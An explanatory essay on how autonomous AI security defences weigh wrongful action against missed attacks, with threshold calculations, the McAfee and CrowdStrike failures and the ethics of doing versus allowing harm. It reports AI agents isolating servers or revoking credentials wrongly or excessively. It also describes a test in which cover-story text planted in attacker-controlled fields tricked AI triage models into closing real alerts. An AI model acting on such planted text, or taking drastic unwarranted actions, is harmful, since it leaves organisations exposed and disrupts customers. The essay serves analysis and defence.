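# Errors of commission and omission when defensive AI systems act on their own

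## What are errors of commission and omission in a defence?

Organisations run software that monitors their computers, accounts and networks for signs of attack. Much of it either alerts a person or blocks a suspicious item, such as an email or a connection. Some systems also disable accounts, end login sessions or cut machines off from the network without waiting for approval. Security teams are beginning to give this work to AI. Like any defence, one with these powers can fail to stop an attack. It can also do damage by acting when there is no attack, or by responding too heavily to a real one.

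An example from *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing autonomous cyber defence, shows the difference. An AI agent observes the mass renaming of files on a critical server. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and holds them for payment, often causes this, but so does an approved migration, in which the company's own staff move data in bulk. The agent cannot tell from the renaming alone which is happening.

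Suppose the company's defence can only raise an alert. If the cause is the migration, an analyst spends a few minutes looking up the planned work and closing the alert. If the cause is ransomware, the encryption continues until somebody reads the alert and acts on it.

A defence that blocks would refuse the renaming itself. This would save the remaining files from ransomware. It would also leave the migration half done, which is a nuisance and occasionally worse, but the server would keep doing its other work.

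The agent in the scenario can do more than that. It isolates the server from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the account under which the server's software runs. This would stop ransomware from spreading from that server, but the cause here is the migration, and customers lose a service they were using. Kang and colleagues invented the case to test their governance scheme, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It shows that the same mistake of judgement could waste a few minutes, stall a job or cause an outage, depending only on what the defence was able to do.

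If the system makes the opposite mistake and takes ransomware for a migration, the result is much the same in all three designs, because it does nothing and the attacker continues. Giving the system more powers makes a wrongful action more harmful but does not make a missed attack any worse.

A defence makes an *error of commission* when it takes an action it should not have taken and the action does harm. It makes an *error of omission* when it fails to act where it should have and the attack does harm. A *filter* only lets through or stops the items that reach it, such as messages, files or requests. An *active response* goes beyond the inspected item and changes the state of an account, machine, website or network. Filters also make errors of commission (a blocked invoice can cost somebody money), but the harm is usually limited to the blocked item.

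The line between filtering and active response is somewhat blurred. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, separates software that only detects incidents from software that can also try to stop them, even if only by dropping a connection. Denning and Strawser, writing on the ethics of active cyber defence, likewise find active elements in ordinary intrusion prevention. Here, a response counts as active if it leaves something changed afterwards. Dropping one connection is therefore filtering, but then barring the sender's address from the whole network is an active response, because the network stays changed.

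Psychologists use the same two terms differently, for errors that people make by relying on an automated aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on work with such aids, defines an omission error as missing a problem because the aid failed to detect it, and a commission error as following the aid's directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one of the report's experiments, which involved no AI, 80 students worked on a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that failed to report six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them although they knew that their gauges were always right.

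*Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies this usage to a language model that audits code with the help of a scanning tool, so the over-reliant party is itself an AI. Both senses can apply to the same incident. If an analyst approves isolating the server because the software recommended it, the approval is the commission error in the psychologists' sense, and the isolation is the defence's error of commission.

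### What "false positive" leaves out

Security engineers use the term "false positive" for a harmless event that a defence treats as an attack. The term is adequate for alerts and simple filters, but it is too coarse for active response because it covers only cases where the target was innocent.

The migration is such a case, and so is another of Kang and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios. Maintenance leaves clocks out of step, and one-time login codes, which depend on the time, start to fail in large numbers. An agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation, locking out only legitimate users.

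A defence can also identify the right target but respond too drastically. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated responders on a practice network and at first allowed them to remove user accounts. The simulated attacker mostly took over the root account, which has full control of a machine. Removing that account broke the machine, so the researchers withdrew the option. This was not a false positive, because the attacker did control the account.

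A defensive action can also harm machines that the attack hasn't affected. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an AI responder, gives the example of quarantining the only active DNS server, the machine that translates names into network addresses. Even if the server is compromised, cutting it off may be a mistake, because every other machine that relies on it can no longer find anything by name. The design therefore has the responder test each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network before applying it to the real one.

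These errors need different remedies. Better detection helps only with the innocent server. For the root account, the defence needed a gentler action, and for the DNS server, it needed information about what depended on the machine.

### When the AI closes the alert

Many security teams receive more alerts than they can read, and a language model can do the first sorting, or *triage*. It reads each alert with its evidence and either passes it to an analyst or closes it as benign, and the only effect of closing it is that nobody else acts on it.

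Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on a simulated corporate network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. Earlier stages of the system had detected 39 attacks, and 59 of the scored alerts gave the model some evidence of an attack. Google's Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59, and a smaller Gemini model closed 31. One attack can raise several alerts, so closing an alert does not always mean losing the attack, and Canale counted the two separately. Gemini 4 left 12 of the 39 attacks with no alert, and the smaller model left 17. Both also removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is why a team would want to use them.

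Wrongly closing an alert is an error of omission. Although the model takes an action, it doesn't disable an account or disconnect a server, and any harm that follows comes from the attacker. The omission is unusual because, unlike in an ordinary miss, there was an alert, and a person might have read it if the AI had not been there.

An attacker can also cause such closures. In another test, Canale had a model write text into fields that an intruder would control, such as a program's command line, and try again whenever the alert stayed open. The smaller model closed 56% of the cases it had not already closed on its own within eight attempts. Plain instructions to ignore the alert rarely worked. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that a debugging tool was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the staff who keep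 services running).

### A ladder of defensive actions

How bad a mistaken action can be depends largely on its *reach*, meaning whether it affects the property of the defender, a customer or a third party, and on whether anyone can undo it. The actions below are ordered roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Action | Reach | Can anyone undo it? | Typical harm when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | None beyond the analyst's time | Nothing to undo | Wasted attention |
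| Filter | The item in transit | Usually, by releasing or resending it | A lost or late message, file or request |
| Contain own assets (*containment*) | The defender's accounts and machines | Usually, by restoring access | An outage for staff and customers |
| Take down others' material (*takedown*) | A customer's or third party's posts, accounts or websites | Often, if the host agrees to restore them | Lost speech or trade in the meantime |
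| Alter others' machines (*counter-hacking*) | A third party's computers | Often not | Damage to a bystander's system, perhaps abroad |

The older way to sort defences is by how far their effects reach. *Into the Gray Zone*, a 2016 report from George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, calls a defence passive if its effects stay inside the defender's own network, as with firewalls and antivirus software. The other extreme is "hacking back", or entering or disrupting outside systems without authorisation. The report calls the measures in between active defence, a broader category than active response because it includes sharing threat information and setting up decoy servers. The report covers measures that people run, not AI.

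Governments have already taken the most intrusive kind of defensive action. *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (Herpig, 2021) examines two government operations from 2021, neither carried out by AI. The FBI obtained a warrant and deleted web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote control, from hacked servers whose owners had not removed them. An international police operation took over the Emotet criminal network and quarantined its malware on the victims' own machines. The paper assesses such operations by the type of effect, including whether it is reversible, and separately by where the affected systems are.

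Whether an action affects only the defender's own systems doesn't determine whether it can be undone, so the distinction matters. A company that wipes its own server may destroy data permanently, while someone else's website, taken down by mistake, can be back the same afternoon. SENTINEL-RL sets its limit by reversibility. The system may cut off a live session on its own, but it needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential.

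*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out criteria for how far to automate an action, ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". That is true, but the harm from a reversible error can still be large, and it may fall on somebody who had no say. For example, reconnecting the server after the migration does not give customers back the hours they lost.

The name of an action also does not determine how serious it is. The same command can be trivial on a test machine and serious on a machine that takes customers' orders. Kang and colleagues distinguish advisory, reversible and high-impact modes of automation, and list freezing a software account on a critical workload as high impact. Yet in their migration scenario, the agent freezes such an account on a critical server, and they classify the agent as working in the reversible mode.

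### Where the AI sits

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a model of automation, not specific to AI, in which a machine can take over four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a defence, the first two amount to detection. In the renaming example, software collects the server's records, estimates whether they show ransomware, chooses isolation over an alert, and sends the command.

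AI can detect an attack and leave the response to ordinary software. Microsoft Defender, which contains compromised machines and disables accounts during an attack, uses several kinds of machine-learning model to work out which assets the attacker controls. Disabling an account afterwards doesn't require AI. Agents built on language models may also choose the action, but most have little freedom to carry it out. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that most of the 35 defensive systems it covered had lower levels of autonomy, with people in control, and only a small minority acted largely alone. Most of the survey's 47 offensive systems ran without human approval. In 2026 Kang and colleagues still described fully unattended cyber defence as "not yet ordinary practice".

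For this reason, some of the evidence on wrongful actions comes from automation without AI, such as fixed rules and scripts, or from operations that people directed. These older cases are a good guide to the effects of a wrongful action, because an isolated server is equally unreachable whether a rule or a neural network isolated it. But they don't reliably show how often an AI would act wrongly.

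### Measuring the errors

*Precision* is the share of a defence's actions that target real attacks. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless events that the defence treats as attacks. The *base rate* is the share of all examined events that are real attacks.

A detector with a very low false-positive rate can still have poor precision if the base rate is even lower. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through a theoretical example, not involving AI, of a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions leave ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, it raises about ten false alarms and its precision is two thirds. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, it raises about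 1,000 false alarms and its precision drops to 2%.

Axelsson worried that the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms, in which case false positives lead to errors of omission. If the same detector triggers an automatic response, false positives cause errors of commission instead. Even at the better setting, a third of the responses would hit something harmless.

Published figures need care because studies use these names for different quantities. In *OpenSec* (2026), a test of AI models as incident responders, the "false positive rate" is the share of test episodes with at least one wrong containment. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, had a rate of 82.5% because it made at least one wrong containment in 33 of 40 episodes. This rate is not the share of harmless events that the model mistook for attacks.

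Precision is also incomplete, because it measures only whether the target was part of an attack, not how the action affected that target or anyone who depended on it. Deleting the compromised root account would count as a correct action even if it broke the machine.

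## How does possible harm change the decision to act?

A defensive system that detects the mass renaming of files on a server can at best estimate the probability that ransomware is the cause. Whether that probability is high enough to justify acting depends on how much damage the action would prevent if there is an attack and how much harm it would do if there is none.

### The action threshold

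Let p be the probability that the event is an attack. Let B be the damage that acting averts if it is one, and H the harm that acting does if it isn't. Acting then brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H, so it does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The right-hand side equals H − p × H. Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

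The fraction on the right is the *action threshold*. H and B can be in any unit, as long as they share it, because only their ratio matters.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back a harmless email does 1 unit of harm and stopping a malicious one prevents 100. An email filter should then act when the probability that an email is malicious is above 1/101, or about 1%, so it should hold back even an email that is 95% likely to be harmless. If isolating a busy server does 500 units of harm when there is no attack and prevents 100 when there is one, the threshold is 500/600, or about 83%. A defensive system that is 80% sure of an attack should leave this server connected and do something milder.

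The same rule is familiar in medicine. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes a "threshold model" in which a doctor treats a patient with a sore throat once the probability of a streptococcal infection passes the point at which treating and not treating are equally good. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule for any two-way classification in which one kind of error is worse than the other, and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. It can likewise be rational for the email filter to block a message that is probably legitimate.

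Intrusion detection researchers have often assumed that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008), for example, treats false alarms as substantially less harmful than undetected intrusions. This is reasonable for software that only raises alerts. Once the software can isolate a server, the harm of acting on a false alarm (H) may exceed the benefit of stopping a real intrusion (B), in which case caution no longer favours acting.

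B is easy to get wrong because isolating the server takes it offline whether or not there is an attack. If the outage does 500 units of harm in both cases, B is 100 only if the attack would have done 600 units of damage. Someone who counts the outage for false alarms but forgets it for real attacks would set B at 600 and get a threshold of 45% instead of 83%. Elkan found this kind of mistake in a well-known dataset on bank loans. Its cost table included a cost for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal.

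If the outage would do more harm than the attack, B is negative, and the defence should leave the server connected even when the attack is certain. Lee, Fan and colleagues made this a rule in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, an early attempt to include such harm in automated defence. They gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost. For an intruder who gains full control of a machine from outside, the damage cost was 100 and the response cost 60, so the system should respond. For a simple scan of the network, the damage cost was 2 and the response cost 5, so the system should only log the event.

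Lee and colleagues also added a penalty for disrupting legitimate activity. They suggested that the penalty for cutting off a legitimate connection could equal the damage from a denial-of-service attack (one that makes a service unavailable) on the same machine. In both cases, the user can't reach the server.

### When attacks are rare

The threshold applies to the probability of attack given the evidence. This probability can be low even after an alarm if attacks are rare enough, as in Axelsson's example of the log records. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

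If a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events, on a network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, only about 9% of its alarms will be right. In every 10,000 events, it will flag about ten harmless ones and almost always the one attack.

This is good enough for the email filter, whose threshold is 1%, but far from good enough for the server. The table shows how precision rises as the false-positive rate falls, and the average gain or loss per alarm from each action at each rate.

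| Harmless events wrongly flagged | Precision | Filter (H = 1, B = 100) | Server isolation (H = 500, B = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | +8 | −446 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | +49 | −202 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 83% | +83 | About −1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | +91 | +45 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | +99 | +94 |

A detector must be about 50 times better than the original before isolating the server breaks even, and 99% precision requires a false-positive rate near one in a million. Catching more attacks barely improves precision. If the original detector caught every attack, its precision would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while halving its false positives would raise it to about 17%. Axelsson therefore called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection.

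These figures depend on what counts as an event. Axelsson counted single log records, nearly all of which are harmless. A response system usually receives cases that earlier software has picked out. If one in 100 of those cases is a real attack, the original detector's precision would be 91% instead of 9%. The 91% figure is somewhat optimistic because the earlier software has removed the easy harmless cases, and the detector would probably be wrong more often about the ones that remain.

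A model's confidence score can be wrong for the same reason. Developers often train a classifier on data in which attacks are much more common than in real life. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the classifier's probabilities when the base rate changes. If a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events rates an event as 99% likely to be an attack, the corrected probability at a base rate of one in 10,000 is about 1%. A rule such as "isolate above 95% confidence" would still isolate the server if it used the uncorrected score.

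A system can also have good overall precision and still take individual actions that aren't worth taking. Suppose it isolates 100 servers, 90 of them with a 95% probability of attack and ten with a probability of 30%. Its precision is about 88%, which is above the threshold of 83%. But isolating the 90 gains 6,300 units and isolating the other ten loses 3,200, so leaving those ten alone would about double the net gain.

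### When other people bear the cost

Whoever sets the threshold may not bear all the harm from mistakes. Suppose that 50 of the 500 units of harm fall on the company that owns the server, as overtime and lost sales, and the other 450 on customers who depend on the service. A company that considers only harm to itself will set the threshold at 50/150, or 33%. When it is 50% sure of an attack, isolating the server gains it 25 units on average, but the company and its customers together lose 200.

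The gap widens when an action affects systems the defender doesn't own. A company that isolates its own server loses the use of it, but if it has a stranger's website taken down by mistake, nearly all of the harm falls on the stranger. A defender who bears none of the harm has a private threshold of zero and would gain by acting on any suspicion. Contracts and legal liability can correct this to the extent that they make the defender pay for other people's losses.

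A defender can also be too passive if it ignores harm to outsiders. A hacked computer that sends spam or attacks strangers may do its owner little damage. Suppose that cleaning it does the owner 50 units of harm if the suspicion is wrong and prevents 100 units if it is right, only 10 of which would have fallen on the owner. A defender that considers only the owner would wait until the probability of a hack passed 83%, even though cleaning the computer reduces the total expected harm once that probability passes 33%.

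### When a person could check first

A defence can also ask a person before it acts, but any attack then continues until the person answers. Let W be the damage an attack does during that wait, and assume for now that the person is always right. Acting at once causes average harm of (1 − p) × H, and waiting causes average harm of p × W, so waiting is better when p × W is less than (1 − p) × H.

Suppose the defence is 90% sure that somebody is attacking the busy server. This is above the 83% threshold, so isolating the server is better than doing nothing. But the defence could also ask a person first. If the attack is slow and the delay would lose 20 of the 100 units at stake, asking loses 18 units on average and isolating the server at once loses 50, so the defence should ask. If ransomware is spreading fast and the delay would lose 80 units, asking loses 72 on average, so the defence should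 isolate the server immediately.

The threshold for acting without a review is H/(H + W), or 96% for the slow attack and 86% for the fast one. It is never lower than the ordinary threshold, because waiting can lose at most the whole benefit of acting.

An attack can do more damage the longer a person takes to review the alert. In a simulation by Canale, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert and 8.9 minutes when the software could act alone. An intruder who is still exploring the network may do little in the extra time of about 20 minutes, but ransomware may finish encrypting files.

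Reviews also take up analysts' time. If that time counts as 1 unit per review, and 80 units can still be saved from the slow attack after the delay, a review is worthwhile when the probability of attack is above about 1.25%. The server's defence should therefore ignore the weakest alarms, act alone on the strongest and ask an analyst about everything in between, including the 9% alarms from the earlier example. At a million events a day, that detector would raise about 1,100 alarms. A small team couldn't keep up, so the delay would grow and W would increase.

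Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer approves every justified action but also 65% of the wrongful ones, which is about how often the students in Skitka's flight experiment followed wrong directives. At 90% certainty and with the slow attack, the expected harm from waiting rises from 18 units to about 51, slightly more than the expected harm from acting at once. Those students weren't security analysts, but the calculation shows how little a review helps if the reviewer mostly agrees with the machine.

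Waiting can also bring in more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a waiting-time policy to address the base-rate problem. Acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Under the earlier assumptions, one alarm makes an attack 9% likely, and a second, independent alarm about the same event would raise this to 99%.

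The evidence needs to be independent because a repeated alert adds almost nothing. For example, a data migration that sets off a rule about renamed files will set it off again a second later. A different kind of signal, such as a login from an unusual place, adds more. *SENTINEL-RL* similarly requires its agent to have evidence from at least two distinct sources before it reaches a verdict.

### When someone can undo the action

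If staff can reverse an action, H depends on how long they take to notice and correct a mistake. Suppose wrongly isolating the server does 100 units of harm an hour, so that a five-hour outage does the 500 units assumed so far. If staff reconnect the server after half an hour, H falls to 50 and the threshold to 33%. If they reconnect it after five minutes, the threshold falls to about 8%, and isolating the server becomes almost as easy to justify as holding back an email.

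Much of this time may pass before anyone realises that something is wrong. If the defence takes a web shop offline, customers will soon complain, but if it disables an account that a program uses once a month, it may be days before anyone notices. The two actions could be equally easy to reverse and still differ greatly in H.

Some harm also remains after the reversal. If isolating the server ruins a half-finished migration, and redoing the work counts as 200 units of harm, then H is at least 200 and the threshold is at least 67%, however quickly staff reconnect the machine.

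The method for undoing an action also has to work after the action has gone wrong. SENTINEL-RL's agent must write a rollback script for every action it proposes, and an analyst can run the script with one click. The script helps only if the affected machine can still receive the command, which many machines could not do after McAfee's faulty update of 2010.

### When one mistake hits every machine

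If a company has 10,000 computers and each has a one in 10,000 chance per day of being wrongly isolated, it will average one wrongful isolation a day. If the errors are unrelated, the company loses about one computer a day, and a technician reconnects it. If the errors all come from one shared rule, all 10,000 computers go down on the same day, once every 27 years on average. The second case is far worse despite the equal averages, because the company has no spare machines to switch to and far too few technicians, so each computer stays down much longer.

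Security software is prone to such errors because its makers send the same update to every customer. Two of the best-known cases, from 2010 and 2024, did not result from decisions by AI.

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update to catch a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) warned that the update also identified svchost.exe, a valid Windows system file, as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. When the antivirus software tried to clean the file, the computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. According to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010), the company said a recent change to its testing process had let the faulty file through.

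McAfee said the problem affected less than half of one per cent of its business accounts, but did not say how many computers that was. Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk* estimated from online posts that at least thousands of computers were affected, and possibly hundreds of thousands. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported guesses of up to 300,000. A forensics executive quoted in InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* said one large US company had 50,000 PCs that kept restarting.

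McAfee released a corrected update the same day and estimated late the next day that most affected systems were running again. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, noted that the tool companies use to distribute McAfee's updates appeared to have spread the faulty one faster, but couldn't reverse the damage because the affected machines had no network connection. Some administrators found a way to repair machines remotely if the system file was still there. Otherwise, a technician had to visit each computer, which the same executive expected to take about 30 minutes per machine. At that rate, repairing 50,000 PCs would take 25,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for more than 100 technicians.

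Much of the harm fell on people who had never dealt with McAfee. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, and police in Kentucky had to shut down their patrol car computers. McAfee offered to reimburse customers for reasonable repair costs, but apparently not for other losses from the outage.

The second failure, in July 2024, was much larger. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company sends out small files of detection rules so that Falcon can recognise new attack techniques quickly without a change to the program itself. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a type of rule introduced that February had 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values.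 Nobody noticed, because the tests and the earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July, a new rule checked that field for a specific value, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist and crashed Windows. The software that checked new rules had passed this one because it was also written for 21 values.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected about 8.5 million Windows devices in those 78 minutes. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it yet, but didn't restart the ones that had crashed. By 29 July, ten days later,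 about 99% of the usual number of Falcon installations on Windows were online again.

McAfee's software mistook a healthy file for a virus and acted on it. CrowdStrike's crashed before it could assess anything, so that case isn't evidence about mistaken verdicts, but it shows how widely and quickly a single fault in a defence can spread. Engineers wrote both companies' rules, and CrowdStrike describes the ones in its faulty file as "separate and distinct" from the AI in its product. One AI model that makes decisions for many customers could still fail in a similar way, because it is likely to misjudge the same harmless event wherever that event occurs.

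Correlation raises the threshold when a mistake would harm more machines than a correct action would help. Suppose a virus has infected ten computers in a company and removing it prevents 100 units of harm on each, so B is 1,000. If the removal rule also matches a healthy file on 10,000 computers, and each wrongful removal does 50 units of harm, H is 500,000. The company should apply the rule everywhere only if it is more than 99.8% sure that the rule is right. Trying the rule on 100 computers first would limit the harm to 5,000 units if the fault shows up there. After the 2024 failure, CrowdStrike began releasing its rules in stages instead of sending them to all customers at once.

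### Estimating the harm and the benefit

All of these calculations need values for H and B, and organisations rarely have good ones. Lee and colleagues warned that expressing every factor in money and probabilities usually gives misleading results, and recommended ranking costs by relative size. *Survivor* (2019), a system that chooses responses to an intrusion, similarly uses labels such as "low" and "high" because it assumes that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions will be missing. The paper acknowledges that such labels can be biased and inaccurate.

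Rough estimates are good enough for some decisions. If the estimate of H/B for the email filter is wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the threshold could lie between 0.1% and 9%, but the filter should still block an email that is 50% likely to be malicious. The same uncertainty about the server gives a threshold between 33% and 98%, which leaves most of the difficult cases undecided. Active response therefore needs better estimates than filtering.

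Working backwards from an existing threshold can help show how it balances the harm from wrongful action against the harm that justified action prevents. In Canale's simulation, one policy isolated a machine when the model was at least 80% confident, and another required at least 95%. If those scores were true probabilities, the first policy would imply that a wrongful isolation does four times as much harm as a justified one prevents, and the second that it does 19 times as much. The people who run a server may not know how much harm an outage would do, but they can probably tell which ratio is closer to the truth for that server.

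A machine's importance doesn't by itself determine the threshold for acting. Lee and colleagues multiplied the damage from an attack by the importance of its target, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall, and suggested doing the same for the cost of responding. Multiplying both by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. The busy server has a high threshold because an outage there would do a lot of harm compared with the harm isolation would prevent, and an equally important machine with a working backup could have a low one.

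B is usually harder to estimate than H, because it depends on what the attacker would have done next. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* penalized automated defenders both for the machines that an attacker took over and for those that the defenders shut down or cut off. One simulated attacker headed straight for the payroll server. With simulated staff at work on the network, doing nothing led to a penalty of 2,883 points. The best automated defender reduced the damage from the attack to 1,655 points but caused 4,157 points of disruption, so it did more harm than the attacker would have done alone. When another attacker roamed the network and took over many more machines, the same defender reduced the total penalty from 10,875 points to 8,597. A real defender would have to decide whether to act without knowing which kind of attacker it was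 facing.

These totals also depend on the researchers' choice of weights, and the researchers caution that a single figure may not capture what users and operators need. The formula gives equal weight to harm that the defence causes and harm that it fails to prevent, which is a moral assumption. Somebody who thinks that causing harm is twice as bad as failing to prevent it would double H, which would raise the threshold for isolating the server from 83% to 91%.

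## Is harm done worse than equal harm not prevented?

Many people think that causing harm needs a stronger justification than letting the same harm happen. If they are right, a defensive system should act only when it is surer of an attack than the formula p > H/(H + B) requires.

A weight, w, on the harm that a wrongful action does can express this view. If it takes w units of prevented harm to justify one unit of harm done, the threshold becomes

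p > wH / (wH + B)

Setting w at 1 gives the original formula. Suppose that wrongly isolating a server does 50 units of harm, because staff reconnect it quickly, and that isolating it during a real attack prevents 100. The threshold for isolating it is then 33% if w is 1 and 60% (150/250) if w is 3. When the probability of attack is 50%, isolating the server prevents 50 units of harm on average and does 25, so a defence with a weight of 3 gives up a net gain of 25 by leaving it connected.

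As w grows, the threshold approaches 100%. A defence that treated harming the innocent as absolutely forbidden would never act, because there is always some chance of harming them.

This formula puts the weight only on mistaken actions, although isolating a server also causes an outage during a real attack. For the busy server, B was 100 because the attack would have done 600 units of damage and the outage did 500. If that outage also counted double, B would be −400 and the defence should never isolate the server. Counting the outage only once makes sense when it harms the same people that isolation protects, much as a surgeon may cut a patient to save that patient's life, but less sense when it harms somebody else.

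### The doctrine of doing and allowing

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett contrasts two stories. In Push, somebody pushes an unbraked vehicle and it rolls over a cliff. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling, and somebody could stop it with a rock but does not. According to the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, doing harm, as in Push, is harder to justify than allowing it, as in Stayback.

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) traces the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it to two kinds of duty. Negative duties, which forbid us to injure people, are generally stronger than positive duties, which require us to help them. A judge should not have an innocent man executed to prevent a riot that will kill five people, because the judge would be killing one person to avoid letting five die. The driver of a runaway trolley may steer it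 away from five people towards one, because the driver will kill somebody either way.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doctrine by appeal to rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that if others were allowed to injure a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would seem "to belong to the human community". Fiona Woollard extends this reasoning to a person's belongings. By the same reasoning, a computer would hardly belong to its owner if any stranger were allowed to disable it whenever the benefit to others exceeded the owner's loss.

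Quinn's claim is about justification, not blame. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter someone's home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Likewise, a security firm that carelessly misses an attack may deserve as much blame as one that carelessly causes an outage, even if causing an outage needs more justification than failing to stop an attack.

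### Arguments against the doctrine

In a pair of cases by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn can reply that neither man has any justification, so they may be equally wicked even if killing is usually harder to justify.

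The line between doing and allowing harm is also hard to draw. In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) argues that nobody can give a coherent defence of a constraint against harming. He gives a counterexample to one obvious test, which counts an agent as doing harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed. A king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king killed him, when the king only let him die.

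An AI that closes a genuine alert raises the same difficulty. If an analyst would otherwise have read the alert, the harm would not have happened without the AI, so the test counts the closure as doing harm. In her later work, Foot counts removing a barrier to harm as allowing the harm, and the analyst's attention was such a barrier. Woollard thinks it can matter whether the barrier belonged to the victim. If the victim owned the alert system, Woollard's account may still count the closure as doing harm.

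Other critics ask why the distinction should matter to the people who get hurt. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on this objection, argues that the distinction is not important to potential victims in the right way. A clinic loses the same day's appointments whether ransomware or a mistaken isolation shuts down its computers. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, make a related argument about a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing, so everyone would prefer the action.

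Frances Kamm replies with a case in which a trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could divert it onto five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander could toss a coin to decide. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must leave the trolley alone. By the same reasoning, a company flooded with attack traffic may not divert it to a stranger's equally busy website.

This suggests that w is above 1, but no single value fits the usual judgements. Most defenders of the doctrine say that nobody may ordinarily kill one person to save five, which puts w above 5. Many say that a bystander may turn a trolley from five people onto one, which puts w below 5, although Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the bystander case, later decided that turning the trolley was wrong. A defence that used a weight would therefore need different values for different situations.

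### Who bears the harm

A guard who watches a burglary and does nothing can't excuse himself by saying he merely allowed it. He accepted a duty to protect the building, and its owner relied on him instead of making other arrangements. Foot remarks that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. A company that sells security monitoring is in much the same position towards its customers, so w should be close to 1 when the harm falls on them.

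Those customers have also consented to some errors, because a firm that switches on automatic isolation, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong, accepts the mistakes in exchange for the protection. If the mistakes do less harm than the attacks would have, and both fall on the same group of customers, each can expect to gain, as in Ritov and Baron's argument. But customers have consented only to errors they could reasonably have foreseen, such as an occasional isolated laptop, and not to losing every computer at once. The firm's own shoppers are a harder case, because nobody asked for their consent, even though isolating a server may protect their data.

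Quinn's argument is strongest when the harm falls on a stranger, who has not consented and usually has nothing to gain. A weight well above 1 is easiest to defend in these cases, such as when a company disables somebody else's website or alters somebody else's computer. Someone who only wants to minimise total harm might still set a high threshold here, because defenders know little about strangers' systems and are likely to underestimate H. A better estimate of H would correct that error, whereas adding a weight for the same reason would count the harm twice.

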